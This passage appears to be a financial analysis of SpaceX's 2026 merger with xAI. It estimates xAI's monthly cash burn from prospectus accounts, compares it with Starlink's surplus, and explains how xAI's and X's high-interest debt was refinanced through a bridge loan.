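Two other suggested motives have less to do with xAI's finances. *xAI Blasts Off*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted that SpaceX could use its manufacturing and launch data to bring AI into its own operations, though SpaceX could have bought that service from xAI. Semafor argued that Musk's empire has always been about reaching Mars. Musk's memo partly supports this, since he wrote that orbital data centers would "fund and enable" bases on the Moon and a civilization on Mars. On this view, xAI was supposed to make money for SpaceX eventually, even if SpaceX had to support it first.

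### Whether a company with $20 billion needed rescuing

The strongest evidence against the rescue theory is that xAI had raised $20 billion a month before the merger, enough to last well over a year at its 2025 rate of spending. The merger was therefore not a bailout in the sense of saving a company that is about to fail.

Supporters of the theory can reply that xAI could not keep raising such sums on its own. Swapnil Amin, a former Tesla director whom Gülen quoted, said xAI "can’t IPO alone" while OpenAI, with ten times the revenue, was raising $100 billion at a valuation of $830 billion. He thought xAI would struggle if investors had to choose between the two. Nobody can test this prediction now that xAI has merged into SpaceX. If Amin was right, Musk could get better terms for xAI by merging it before its money ran low.

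SpaceX had no spare money either. Axios reported that it was going public "out of capital necessity", because its construction projects needed more than private investors could easily provide. SpaceX could offer xAI a share of the money from its planned stock market sale, which at the time of the merger it hoped would raise $50 billion, two and a half times xAI's January round. The financial motive therefore makes most sense as a plan to raise money for both companies at once, using Starlink's growth and the promise of AI to attract buyers.

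The proposed motives differ in whether they depend on xAI's cash burn, and in how well they explain the timing.

| Possible motive | Would it apply if xAI had covered its own costs? | Does it explain February 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers in orbit | Yes | Poorly: the first tests were almost two years away |
| Money for xAI | No | Partly: xAI had cash, but the share sale was close |
| A stronger story for the share sale | Yes | Yes |
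| An exit for xAI's investors | Yes, but with less urgency | Yes |
| Simpler control | Yes | Yes: a merger would be harder after the listing |

Most of these motives are compatible. Musk could believe in orbital data centers and still need money for the ones on Earth, where xAI would have to train its models for at least the next two years. The orbital plan also gave investors a reason to want xAI inside SpaceX, which could help sell shares. Any merger completed before the listing would have given xAI's backers an exit and made the approval process easier, whatever Musk's main reason was.

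Funding xAI and improving the share sale were harder to reconcile. The more of SpaceX's money xAI would use, the less attractive the combined company would be to investors who mainly wanted rockets and Starlink. Musk could pursue both goals only if enough investors saw xAI's spending as necessary for future growth.

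## Audited accounts: what xAI spent and on what

The leaked figure of about $1 billion a month was close for 2025 but far too low by early 2026. The accounts in SpaceX's prospectus imply that its AI segment burned about $1.16 billion a month in 2025 and about $2.8 billion a month in the first quarter of 2026. Only the annual accounts were audited.

### Three measures of the same year

In 2025, the AI segment had revenue of $3,201 million, an operating loss of $6,355 million and adjusted EBITDA of minus $1,237 million. It spent $12,727 million on capex. Its monthly loss averaged about $0.1 billion by adjusted EBITDA and $0.5 billion by operating loss. Adding capex to the EBITDA loss gives a burn of almost $1.2 billion a month.

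To get from the operating loss to adjusted EBITDA, SpaceX added back $3,568 million of depreciation and amortization, $1,063 million of share-based pay and $487 million of restructuring charges. The $3,568 million includes amortization of the brand and technology that came with Twitter, which is unrelated to chips.

Unlike depreciation and share-based pay, restructuring charges normally require cash payments eventually. They rose in 2025 because of settlements with former Twitter employees laid off from 2022 onward. If the company paid the full $487 million in 2025, the segment's burn was $1.20 billion a month instead of $1.16 billion.

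Most of the difference between the operating loss and the burn comes from equipment. The segment paid $12.7 billion for long-lived assets in 2025 but recorded $3.6 billion of depreciation and amortization, so most of the cost of those assets will be expensed in later years. Digital Applied's headline that xAI burned $6.4 billion used the operating loss, which is less than half of the estimated burn.

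### The estimated burn

For 2025, the calculation is (1,237 + 12,727) ÷ 12, or $1,164 million a month. For the first quarter of 2026, it is (609 + 7,723) ÷ 3, or $2,777 million a month. The table uses the same method for 2024, when adjusted EBITDA was positive and offset a little of the capex, and for the first quarter of 2025.

| AI segment, $ million | 2024 | 2025 | January to March 2025 | January to March 2026 |
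|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 2,620 | 3,201 | 727 | 818 |
| Operating loss | 1,561 | 6,355 | 936 | 2,469 |
| Adjusted EBITDA | +347 | −1,237 | −112 | −609 |
| Capex | 5,633 | 12,727 | 2,567 | 7,723 |
| Estimated burn | 5,286 | 13,964 | 2,679 | 8,332 |
| Estimated burn per month | 440 | 1,164 | 893 | 2,777 |

Quarterly cash burn more than tripled in a year, while revenue grew 12.5 percent. Capital expenditure made up 91 percent of the burn in 2025 and 93 percent in early 2026. If the segment had bought no equipment in 2025, it would have burned about $100 million a month before interest.

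### Interest, leases, rebates and timing

The estimate leaves out interest, which is probably the largest omission for 2025. SpaceX as a whole had $1,945 million of interest expense that year. xAI and X probably accounted for most of it, because SpaceX owed nothing on its own main credit line at year-end and attributes the increase in interest partly to financing for AI chips. Assigning all of the interest to the AI segment would raise the burn to $1.33 billion a month. Doing the same with the $664 million of interest in the first quarter of 2026 gives almost exactly $3.0 billion a month. Both figures are probably too high because interest expense includes some fees that the company had paid earlier and was spreading over the life of its loans.

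The estimate also omits some lease payments. Ordinary rent counts as a running cost, so adjusted EBITDA already includes it. But when a company leases equipment for most of its useful life, accountants treat the lease much like a purchase with a loan. They record the cost as amortization and interest, which adjusted EBITDA excludes, and the payments don't count as capex either. If a company leases chips this way, its monthly payments don't appear in the estimate. At the end of March 2026, SpaceX owed at least $5.8 billion in future lease payments, of which $1.0 billion was due by the end of the year. That total also covers ordinary rent and its other businesses' leases, so the missing amount is smaller.

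SpaceX reports product rebates separately from capex, and it received $1,195 million more of them in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. If they were all for AI equipment, the segment's burn that quarter was closer to $2.4 billion a month than $2.8 billion. That assumption is plausible because xAI had told investors in 2025 to expect a large rebate from a manufacturer.

The estimate also depends on when the company pays its bills. Some of the capital spending in early 2026 may have been for equipment delivered in 2025, which would make the burn look too low for 2025 and too high for the first quarter of 2026.

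Allowing for interest, restructuring payments and rebates, xAI probably burned between $1.1 billion and $1.4 billion a month in 2025 and between $2.4 billion and $3.0 billion a month in the first quarter of 2026. Even the lowest figure for that quarter is more than twice the rate reported in news coverage of the merger.

### What X adds to the figures

The segment differs from the business in the leaked documents, which had revenue of just over $200 million in the first nine months of 2025. Most of the segment's $3.2 billion in revenue came from X. SpaceX says X generated substantially all of the segment's revenue in 2023 and 2024, through advertising, subscriptions and data licensing.

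Including X in the segment probably makes the burn look smaller than xAI's alone. In 2023, the segment spent only $186 million on research and had adjusted EBITDA of $1,222 million and capex of $463 million. X therefore produced a surplus of roughly $0.8 billion that year before interest. Its advertising revenue fell by $595 million in 2024 as advertisers left, then recovered by $116 million in 2025, so X may still have had a surplus when xAI's spending took off.

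A surplus at X would also explain an apparent contradiction between the leaks and the accounts. The leaked documents showed an EBITDA loss of $2.4 billion by September 2025, but the segment's adjusted EBITDA loss for the whole year was about half that. If the leaked loss left out X's revenue, both figures can be right. At the leaked pace, xAI alone would have had an EBITDA loss of about $3.2 billion for the year. Adding all of the segment's capex gives a burn of $15.9 billion, or $1.33 billion a month. This estimate is rough because some of the capex was for X and xAI's running costs may have changed in the last quarter.

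After xAI bought X in March 2025, it could use X's surplus to pay its own bills, but it also had to pay the interest on X's debt. The segment figures plus interest therefore measure how much new money the combined business needed. The higher figure for xAI alone is a better guide to the cost of developing Grok.

### Chips, cloud computing and staff

The segment's research costs rose from $1,176 million in 2024 to $5,064 million in 2025, which accounts for most of the increase in its operating loss. These costs are mainly for training Grok and developing products based on it. SpaceX explains the increase by type of cost, as it does for the first quarter of 2026.

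| Increase in AI research costs, $ million | 2025 compared with 2024 | January to March 2026 compared with a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation of AI chips | 1,673 | 908 |
| Cloud computing and data center infrastructure | 1,440 | 301 |
| Staff (including some overhead in 2025) | 775 | 262 |
| Total | 3,888 | 1,471 |

Chip depreciation made up 43 percent of the increase in 2025 and 62 percent in early 2026. It reflects chips that xAI had mostly paid for in earlier months, and it will continue for years even if xAI stops buying chips. The cloud and infrastructure costs, which include computing that xAI rents from other companies, are closer to cash spending. They rose by $301 million in the first quarter of 2026, compared with an average rise of $360 million a quarter in 2025. Their share of the increase fell from 37 percent to 20 percent because chip depreciation was rising much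 faster than before.

Much of the staff pay in these accounts was in shares rather than cash. The segment's spending on staff and related overhead, across research, administration and the cost of running its services, rose by about $1.38 billion in 2025. Share-based pay made up about three quarters of that increase, rising from $16 million to $1,063 million. The remaining increase of about $340 million comes to less than $30 million a month. New hires therefore added little to xAI's cash burn compared with data centers, although Bloomberg had named recruiting as one of the main causes of its spending. The share awards also diluted the stakes of existing owners.

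The leaked documents put share-based pay at almost $160 million for the first nine months of 2025. This fits the $49 million SpaceX reports for the segment in the first quarter, but it means around $900 million of the year's total fell in the last three months. This late jump explains part of the segment's large operating loss for 2025 but did not affect how quickly xAI used up its cash.

Other costs had little to do with training AI. The segment's legal expenses rose by $189 million in 2025, and it paid $45 million more in revenue shares and fees to people who post on X.

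### What the money bought at Colossus

SpaceX says the increase in AI capex went mainly toward expanding its ground-based data centers, including construction and equipment, but it doesn't break down the total in that discussion. It does describe several of the chip clusters that xAI installed.

| Cluster | Chips | Power for computing, megawatts | Days to bring online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus, first | About 100,000 H100 | About 130 | 122 |
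| Colossus II, first | About 110,000 GB200 | About 210 | 91 |
| Colossus II, second | 110,000 GB300 | 220 | 64 |
| Colossus II, planned expansion | At least 220,000 GB300 | Over 400 | Not yet complete |

Nvidia makes all of these chips, and each new generation needs more electricity. The first Colossus cluster uses about 1.3 kilowatts per chip and the second cluster at Colossus II uses 2.0, so xAI had to build more power and cooling capacity per chip. The three completed clusters in the table add up to about 560 megawatts, a little over half of the 1 gigawatt xAI had installed by March 2026.

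The research firm SemiAnalysis, whose figures SpaceX quotes, estimates that a typical AI company spends about 70 percent of the cost of a data center on processors and other critical computing equipment. The other 30 percent goes on construction, which includes the building, its electrical and cooling systems and the connection to the grid. If the $12.7 billion of capex in 2025 was split the same way, about $8.9 billion went on computing equipment and $3.8 billion on everything else.

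xAI may not match the typical split. It saved on buildings by moving into existing industrial sites, including an old factory for the first Colossus cluster, and SpaceX says construction at Colossus II cost considerably less per megawatt than industry benchmarks. But xAI also built its own power supply, which many data center companies leave to a utility.

Both sites started up almost entirely on electricity that xAI generated. SpaceX says the natural gas plant xAI built at Colossus II, with a capacity of about a gigawatt, can power the whole site. SpaceX expects the plant to remain the main source of power there, even as the site uses more grid electricity over time. The original Colossus buys electricity from the grid when it is available and uses its own generators and batteries when the utility restricts supply. The batteries are Tesla Megapacks, and SpaceX says the installation is the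 world's largest of its kind. SpaceX has promised to pay for the grid upgrades that its data centers require.

SpaceX includes the running cost of energy in broader categories. Infrastructure costs include energy for operating Grok and X, along with leases, maintenance and bandwidth, while research costs include generating power for training. A rough calculation suggests that the energy bill is small compared with the burn. If the full gigawatt of chips ran without a break, cooling and other losses added 20 percent, and electricity cost an assumed $60 per megawatt-hour, the bill would be about $630 million a year, or $53 million a month. That is less than 2 percent of the burn in early 2026, and it would still be less than 4 percent at twice the price.

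Energy probably affected the burn more through the cost of power plants and batteries. xAI paid for generators up front so that it could start training its models sooner, whereas a company that waits for a grid connection pays for most of its electricity in monthly bills. Power equipment also lasts longer than chips. At the rates SpaceX uses, $1 billion of servers adds $167 million to $200 million a year to depreciation, while $1 billion of data center infrastructure adds $40 million to $50 million. Infrastructure spending therefore adds less to each year's operating loss, though it uses just as much cash at the start.

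### How long $20 billion would have lasted

At the 2025 burn rate of $1.16 billion a month, the $20 billion from xAI's January funding round would have lasted about 17 months, until June 2027. At the first-quarter 2026 rate, it would have lasted just over seven months, until August 2026. If we use the range that allows for interest and rebates, the second estimate becomes about seven to eight months.

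Seven months is short for a company that raises rounds of this size. xAI would have needed to start looking for its next investors by the spring, probably for another $20 billion or more to keep building at the same pace. At its 2025 rate of spending, it could have waited until the following winter.

Both answers assume that xAI still had all $20 billion in January, but it may not have. SpaceX says the combined company's proceeds from selling shares were $7.4 billion higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. If all $20 billion had arrived as equity in January, the increase should have been much larger, unless the companies had also sold a lot of shares in early 2025. Investors may have paid in part of the money before the end of 2025, and xAI may have spent some of it by January. But xAI probably also had some cash left from earlier rounds.

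The change in the combined company's cash balance doesn't show how much xAI spent. *SpaceX’s IPO filing*, by the investment research firm Morningstar, reports that SpaceX's cash fell from $24.75 billion to $15.85 billion in the first quarter. Some of that cash went into marketable securities, which SpaceX can usually sell when it needs money. It bought $7.5 billion more of them than in the same quarter of 2025. SpaceX also raised money from lenders and shareholders during the quarter, which offset some of its spending.

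### Whether the merger caused the faster spending

SpaceX owned xAI for 58 of the 90 days in the first quarter of 2026, so some of the increase in spending could be a result of the merger rather than a reason for it. In *6 Charts on SpaceX's Pre-IPO Financials*, Morningstar wrote that SpaceX had further increased its spending after the acquisition and that Starlink was effectively subsidizing xAI. SpaceX restated its earlier accounts to include xAI, so the increase is real, but its timing does not show that the merger caused it.

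The merger could have encouraged xAI to spend faster. As part of a larger company that was about to sell shares to the public, xAI had less reason to save cash in case investors lost interest. SpaceX says in the prospectus that AI capex will grow as quickly as it can deploy power and computing equipment, a policy that limits spending by how fast xAI can build rather than by how much money it has.

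xAI's spending had started to accelerate before the merger. SpaceX's accounts and the leaked figure of $7.8 billion for January to September 2025 together give a rough timeline, if the leaked figure covers only investment.

| Period | AI capex, $ billion a month |
|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | 0.86 |
| April to September 2025 | 0.87 |
| October to December 2025 | 1.64 |
| January to March 2026 | 2.57 |

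On these figures, capex almost doubled in the last quarter of 2025. If the $7.8 billion also included running costs, xAI had spent less than that on equipment by September, and its capex must have risen even more sharply afterward. Subtracting the leaked EBITDA loss of $2.4 billion from the $7.8 billion would put capex at about $2.4 billion a month from October to December, nearly as high as in the quarter of the merger.

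The time it takes to build a data center also suggests that xAI had planned much of the spending in advance. The second cluster at Colossus II took 64 days to bring online, even though the site was already running. By the end of March, SpaceX had owned xAI for less time than that. Before the merger, xAI already planned to add another building near Memphis and a new site in Mississippi. The January funding round could have led xAI to spend more with or without a merger.

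The merger could still have had some effect. If xAI's capex in January stayed at $1.64 billion, it must have averaged about $3.0 billion a month in February and March. SpaceX may have paid suppliers sooner or approved purchases that xAI would have delayed. xAI could also have spent more freely in January because Musk already expected to merge the companies.

The spending rate at the end of 2025 and xAI's plans to expand are therefore the best guide to what Musk knew when he agreed to the merger. At $1.64 billion to $2.4 billion a month for equipment alone, $20 billion would have lasted roughly eight to twelve months, so xAI was on course to need another very large funding round within the year. That rate makes a financial motive more plausible than the 2025 average does, especially if Musk wanted xAI to keep building faster than it could afford on its own.

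## Audited accounts: whether Starlink's earnings could cover xAI

Starlink could not have covered xAI's cash burn in 2025. After paying for its own satellites and equipment, Starlink had about $3.0 billion left, roughly a fifth of the $14 billion that the AI segment burned. SpaceX's rocket business needed slightly more than that $3.0 billion.

### How Starlink makes its money

In 2025 the Connectivity segment had revenue of $11,387 million, operating income of $4,423 million and adjusted EBITDA of $7,168 million. Consumers accounted for $7,208 million of the revenue, and companies and governments for the other $4,179 million. Revenue from each group grew by about half in a year.

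Starlink's consumer revenue grew because it gained subscribers. Their number doubled in 2025, while the average monthly payment fell from $91 to $81, and then to $66 by the first quarter of 2026. SpaceX attributes the decline mainly to expansion abroad and cheaper plans, and expects it to continue for the next few years.

Starlink could charge less and still earn more because satellites already in orbit can serve extra customers at little cost. Its revenue rose by $3,788 million in 2025 and its adjusted EBITDA by $3,319 million, so it kept 88 cents of each additional dollar before paying for new satellites.

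Those satellites are the expensive part, and their cost appears in capex. Starlink accounted for 122 of SpaceX's 165 Falcon launches in 2025. SpaceX adds the cost of each Starlink launch to that of the satellites on board and depreciates the two together, and the Space segment records no revenue for the flight. Connectivity capex, which also includes ground equipment, came to $4,178 million.

### What was left after satellites and rockets

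The Space segment had adjusted EBITDA of $653 million in 2025, after spending $3,004 million on Starship research and development. Its capex was $3,832 million, nearly twice as much as in 2024, mainly because SpaceX was building Starship launch sites. The table subtracts capex from adjusted EBITDA for each segment, the same method used to estimate xAI's burn.

| $ million | EBITDA, 2025 | Capex, 2025 | Left over, 2025 | EBITDA, Jan–Mar 2026 | Capex, Jan–Mar 2026 | Left over, Jan–Mar 2026 |
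|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | 7,168 | 4,178 | +2,990 | 2,087 | 1,332 | +755 |
| Space | 653 | 3,832 | −3,179 | −351 | 1,052 | −1,403 |
| Connectivity and Space together | 7,821 | 8,010 | −189 | 1,736 | 2,384 | −648 |
| AI | −1,237 | 12,727 | −13,964 | −609 | 7,723 | −8,332 |

Rockets and Starlink together were $189 million short in 2025, so on this measure SpaceX had no surplus for xAI. The Information had reported a similar split in April 2026, before the accounts were public. It put free cash flow at about $3 billion for Starlink, minus $3 billion for the launch business and nearly minus $14 billion for AI, according to *SpaceX IPO Watch* (Sri, 2026).

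In the first quarter of 2026, Starlink's surplus would have covered 9 percent of the AI segment's burn. Starlink had twice as many subscribers as a year earlier, but its surplus was slightly below the previous year's $804 million because capital spending had risen 64 percent and the average subscriber was paying 23 percent less. Over the same period, the Space segment's shortfall grew from $535 million to $1,403 million. SpaceX was spending more on Starship and flew seven Falcon launches for customers, down from 12.

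Musk could still have expected Starlink to contribute much more later. By the same calculation, Starlink was $853 million short in 2023 and had $351 million left in 2024, and its result improved by $3.8 billion from 2023 to 2025. Caleb Henry of the research firm Quilty Space expected about 17 million subscribers by the end of 2026, up from 10.3 million in March, in Via Satellite's *Assessing SpaceX Finances, Addressable Market, and the AI Pitch Ahead of IPO* (2026). But Pierre Lionnet of Eurospace, a trade association, thought Starlink might not be able to serve more than 25 to 30 million households profitably unless Starship made launches cheaper. Even if Starlink's surplus had doubled in 2026, it would have covered only about two months of the AI segment's burn at the first-quarter rate.

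### Interest, tax and customers who pay in advance

Subtracting capital expenditure from adjusted EBITDA gives a figure close to SpaceX's total cash burn, about $14 billion in 2025. But it leaves out interest, tax and customers' advance payments, which affected some segments more than others.

SpaceX paid $1,476 million of interest in 2025, most of it probably on xAI's and X's debts, and $154 million of income tax. Advance payments, mainly from rocket customers and Starlink's corporate and government customers, added $1,929 million to its cash, more than the interest and tax combined. Crediting all of these payments to rockets and Starlink turns their $189 million shortfall into a surplus of about $1.7 billion. The same adjustment gives them a surplus of $1.3 billion in 2024 and $0.3 billion in 2023.

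These surpluses fit Musk's statement two months before the merger that SpaceX "has been cash flow positive for many years", quoted in Reuters' *Elon Musk denies $800B SpaceX valuation reports* (2025). He was probably right, but $1.7 billion would have paid for only about six weeks of the AI segment's burn in 2025. At the end of that year, SpaceX also held $12.1 billion in advance payments for launches and internet service that it still had to provide.

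Starlink's surplus already had another use. In September 2025 SpaceX agreed to buy radio spectrum from EchoStar, a satellite company, so that Starlink could offer better service to ordinary phones. The companies enlarged the deal to $19.6 billion in November, including up to $8.5 billion in cash or debt repayment at closing, which SpaceX expects in November 2027. Until then SpaceX is paying the interest on some of EchoStar's debt, an expected $1.241 billion in 2026. SpaceX committed to this expense before the merger, and it equals about two-fifths of Starlink's 2025 surplus.

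### What SpaceX could have cut

SpaceX chose to spend heavily on Starship. If it had held the Space segment's research and capex at their 2024 levels, it would have saved about $3.0 billion in 2025. The rocket and Starlink businesses would then have had $2.8 billion left over, enough to cover about ten weeks of the AI segment's cash burn at its 2025 rate, or one month at its early 2026 rate.

More drastic cuts would not have been enough either. If SpaceX had stopped all Starship research and all capex in the Space segment, and Starlink had bought only enough equipment to replace what wore out (roughly its depreciation of $2,376 million), the two businesses would have had about $8.4 billion left, $5.5 billion less than the AI segment burned.

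Cutting Starship would also have delayed the orbital data centers that were the official reason for the merger. In the prospectus, SpaceX says it may instead reduce capital spending in the AI segment and move the money to other segments if its data center needs turn out smaller than expected.

### Whether cheap launches flatter Starlink

Some analysts think even the $3.0 billion is misleading, because SpaceX charges Starlink only what a launch costs. According to Sri, Gordon Johnson of GLJ Research estimated that outside customers pay about $74 million for a Falcon 9 launch and Starlink pays about $28 million. The satellite analyst Tim Farrar said Starlink would lose money if it paid full price.

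By Johnson's figures, paying full prices would have added $46 million to the cost of each launch, or $5.6 billion for the 122 launches in 2025. Starlink would have had a shortfall of $2.6 billion after capex instead of a surplus of $3.0 billion. It would probably still have made an operating profit, because SpaceX spreads launch costs over about five years. Each launch would have added $9.2 million a year in depreciation, so eliminating Starlink's $4.4 billion of operating income would have taken about 480 launches. SpaceX made 274 Starlink launches from 2023 to 2025. Farrar's claim therefore holds for cash but probably not for operating profit.

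Launch prices affect what Starlink would be worth on its own, but not what SpaceX could afford to give xAI, because every extra dollar Starlink paid for a launch would have been revenue for the Space segment. Starlink and the Space segment together would still have been $189 million short.

### In what sense Starlink subsidizes xAI

After the accounts became public, many outlets described Starlink as funding xAI. Morningstar called this a subsidy, and Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX, Ready to Go Public in Massive IPO* said in its headline that Starlink was "paying the bills". A Reuters analysis published a month before the prospectus, *At SpaceX, AI is burning the cash that Starlink earns* (2026), had already contrasted SpaceX with Microsoft and Google's parent company Alphabet, which pay for AI out of large operating cash flows. It said SpaceX was "bankrolling" AI with revenue from rockets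 and satellites.

Connectivity, Starlink's segment, was the only one with an operating profit in 2025. Its $4,423 million offset the Space segment's $657 million loss and 59 percent of the AI segment's $6,355 million loss. Starlink could have covered xAI's running costs, excluding interest and equipment purchases, because the AI segment's adjusted EBITDA loss was about a sixth of Connectivity's adjusted EBITDA.

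But most of the AI segment's burn went on equipment, and Starlink could not pay for that on top of its own satellites and Starship. It is also impossible to say which of SpaceX's bills Starlink's money pays, because the company's bank balance would be the same whether Starlink funded xAI and outside investors funded Starship, or the reverse. SpaceX's businesses together spent $14 billion more than they took in, and the money had to come from somewhere else. Reuters acknowledged this when it compared SpaceX's cash burn to that of a late-stage startup.

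It is also premature to say that Starlink subsidized xAI in 2025, when xAI was still a separate company with its own shareholders and lenders. The restated accounts leave out any payments between the companies that year. Net financing was $26.4 billion, mostly from selling shares and from borrowing for the AI business. The companies' combined cash more than doubled during the year, from $11.4 billion to $24.7 billion, despite the cash burn.

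SpaceX had used one business to help build another before. It says it paid for Starlink with the Space segment's earnings and new money from investors, and it presents AI as the next step. But the AI segment burned $8.3 billion in the first three months of 2026, almost as much as the little over $9 billion of equity SpaceX raised for rockets and Starlink in the 24 years after its founding. Henry told Via Satellite that Starlink had become the cash generator for SpaceX's next big projects, but still thought xAI's debt was "the clear driving force behind the IPO".

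### The $8 billion profit that commentators cited

Before the merger, Reuters reported that SpaceX had made a profit of $8 billion on revenue of $15 billion to $16 billion. That profit was EBITDA, according to Oninvest's *Reuters: Musk's SpaceX has $8 billion in profits in 2025*. PitchBook (2026), which didn't have access to SpaceX's accounts, used its own model to estimate EBITDA of $7.5 billion on revenue of nearly $16 billion.

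Both estimates were close to the audited figures, which were $15.5 billion in revenue and $7.8 billion in adjusted EBITDA for rockets and Starlink together. Starlink brought in 74 percent of revenue, within the range of 50 to 80 percent that Reuters' sources had also given.

In April 2026, Reuters relayed a report by The Information that SpaceX had lost nearly $5 billion in 2025, and also cited the earlier figure of an $8 billion profit. The two figures are compatible because the later one includes xAI and X and counts many more costs.

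| From the estimate to the reported loss, 2025 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Adjusted EBITDA of rockets and Starlink | 7,821 |
| Adjusted EBITDA of the AI segment | −1,237 |
| Depreciation and amortization, all segments | −6,701 |
| Share-based pay | −1,947 |
| Restructuring and impairments | −525 |
| Interest, tax and other items | −2,348 |
| Net loss | −4,937 |

More than half of the $12.8 billion difference is depreciation and amortization, and almost half of that came from rockets and Starlink. SpaceX without xAI therefore had an operating profit of $3.8 billion, much less than the "$8 billion in profit".

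SpaceX's rocket and Starlink businesses spent slightly more than their entire EBITDA on their own capex in 2025. Outsiders could not see that in February 2026, and comparing the $8 billion with a burn of $1 billion a month, as Futurum Group's note did, made SpaceX look able to pay two-thirds of xAI's bills. Musk could see it, so if he merged the companies to fund xAI, he had good reason to expect most of the money to come from lenders and new shareholders.

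## Loans and share sales: how the merger changed xAI's access to capital

Within about a month of the merger, SpaceX replaced $17.5 billion of xAI's and X's debt, which carried interest of roughly 10 to 12.5 percent a year, with a bank loan at 4.58 percent. In June 2026 SpaceX raised $85.7 billion from new shareholders and $25 billion from bonds. xAI had never borrowed so cheaply or raised so much at once. The interest saved was small compared with xAI's spending, so the main benefit was access to far more money.

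### What xAI and X owed

SpaceX lists the debts in a note to its accounts. Some of the interest rates depend on the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), a benchmark for overnight loans backed by US government bonds. The effective rate also includes the cost of arranging the loan, spread over its life.

| Owed at the end of 2025 | $ million | Contract rate | Effective rate | Due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
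| X term loan B-1 | 6,504 | SOFR + 6.5 points | 12.4% | 2029 |
| X term loan B-3 | 5,966 | 9.5% | 9.8% | 2029 |
| xAI fixed-rate loan | 995 | 12.5% | 11.9% | 2030 |
| xAI floating-rate loan | 995 | SOFR + 7.25 points | 12.5% | 2030 |
| xAI secured notes | 3,000 | 12.5% | – | 2030 |
| Chip leases counted as debt | 4,507 | – | – | – |
| Other leases counted as debt | 1,237 | – | – | – |
| Small loans and old Twitter bonds | 82 | – | – | – |

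X's two term loans date back to Musk's purchase of Twitter. Banks led by Morgan Stanley lent $13 billion for the purchase in 2022 and could not sell the debt to investors until early 2025, according to Outlook Business' *SpaceX Sells $25 Bn Bonds to Refinance Elon Musk's X, xAI Debt*. X had pledged nearly all its assets as collateral, which had a book value of $42.1 billion.

The chip leases are with Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm whose founder, Antonio Gracias, is a SpaceX director. In November 2025 an xAI subsidiary sold AI hardware to Valor and leased it back. Under accounting rules this did not count as a sale, so SpaceX records it as a loan. A second deal, signed in January 2026 and amended after the merger, added $5.4 billion.

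The other leases probably also cover AI equipment, because the combined company had no leases of this type until 2024, when xAI was building Colossus. SpaceX values them using an average interest rate of 22.6 percent, and they cost $317 million in interest in 2025.

SpaceX could borrow much more cheaply than xAI. In February 2025, a year before the merger, banks gave SpaceX an unsecured $1.5 billion credit line at SOFR plus 0.75 to 1.25 points. Four months later, xAI agreed to pay SOFR plus 7.25 points on a secured loan. Musk ran both companies, so he could easily have known that xAI was paying at least six points more than SpaceX.

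### The difficult debt sale of June 2025

xAI's $5 billion debt sale began on 2 June 2025, with a deadline of 17 June for investors to commit, as Amodeo and Wagner (2025), in *Musk’s xAI selling $5 billion in debt through Morgan Stanley*, reported. The money was for general corporate purposes, which could include the Colossus data center. xAI initially discussed paying 7 points over the benchmark on the floating-rate loan and about 12 percent on the notes. Investors had already shown interest in more than $3.5 billion of the debt, according to iTiger's *Musk Taps Investors for Billions Days After Washington Exit*.

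That interest did not grow as quickly as xAI needed. xAI offered a higher yield and extended the deadline from a Tuesday to the following Friday, according to *Musk Struggles to Raise Capital for xAi after Tiff with Trump*. Morgan Stanley sold the debt on a "best efforts" basis, so it did not guarantee how much it would sell or put in its own money. The banks that financed the Twitter purchase had taken that risk and were left holding that deal's debt for over two years.

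xAI did raise the full $5 billion. Investors ordered 1.5 times the amount on offer, compared with 2.5 to 3 times in similar sales, according to Catenaa's *Musk’s xAI Closes $5 Billion Debt Deal Despite Modest Demand*. Other US companies with junk ratings, meaning a relatively high risk of default, were paying 7.6 percent on average, while xAI paid 12.5 percent on its notes and had no credit rating at all. Three investors who declined to buy told Reuters that xAI was unprofitable and risky, and mentioned the debt Musk had used to buy Twitter. The sale also coincided with a public quarrel between Musk and President Trump, which may have put off some buyers.

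The eventual lenders included funds that specialize in private loans to companies. Octus' *SpaceX Lines Up $20B Goldman Sachs-Led Bridge Loan* names Apollo, Fidelity and Vista funds among the holders of xAI's debt.

xAI's credit improved over the following months. SpaceX estimates that the $3.0 billion of secured notes were worth $3.17 billion at the end of 2025, which implies that investors would have accepted a yield of just under 11 percent. xAI had also signed its first lease with Valor and was selling shares in its $20 billion funding round, though its debt remained expensive.

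According to the prospectus, xAI had authorized 265 million new preferred shares for that funding round at $75.46 each, or $20.0 billion in total, so the round was equity. It had issued $13.5 billion of them by 31 December 2025. Another $2 billion was to come from Tesla, but that investment had to wait for regulatory approval and became an investment in SpaceX shares in March. xAI had therefore received at most about $18 billion from the round before the merger and had probably begun spending it in 2025.

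SpaceX was helping to fund xAI before the merger. It held about 55 million xAI preferred shares from an earlier round in 2025, and those shares would have cost $2.0 billion at the issue price. So Musk could move some of SpaceX's money into xAI without a merger.

### The $20 billion bridge loan

On 2 March 2026, four weeks after the merger, SpaceX took out a $20 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan to be replaced by longer-term financing. That day, Bloomberg's *Musk’s X, xAI to Repay $17.5 Billion Debt as SpaceX IPO Nears* (2026) reported that Morgan Stanley was telling xAI's and X's lenders to expect full repayment, without saying where the money would come from. Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX refinanced debt with stopgap $20 billion loan before IPO filing* (2026) made the bridge loan public seven weeks later.

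The loan is unsecured, so the banks have no collateral to seize if SpaceX fails to repay. Its interest rate is SOFR plus 0.75 to 1.75 percentage points, depending on SpaceX's credit rating, and the effective rate at the end of March was 4.58 percent. At that rate, every $1 billion borrowed costs about $46 million a year in interest, compared with $125 million at the 12.5 percent xAI paid on its notes.

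SpaceX used the bridge loan to repay the five large xAI and X debts at the top of the table, which together cost about $2.0 billion a year at their effective rates. A full year's interest on the new loan would be about $916 million. The Next Web's *SpaceX used a $20 billion bridge loan to slash Musk’s debt costs* also gives a figure of around $900 million, roughly half the previous cost.

Repaying the old debts cost $18.9 billion, including $1.163 billion in penalties for repaying early. SpaceX also had to write off the remaining cost of arranging the old loans, which brought its total recorded loss to $1.526 billion. Borrowing the $18.9 billion through the bridge loan saved about $1.1 billion a year, so it would take a year or slightly longer to recover the penalties.

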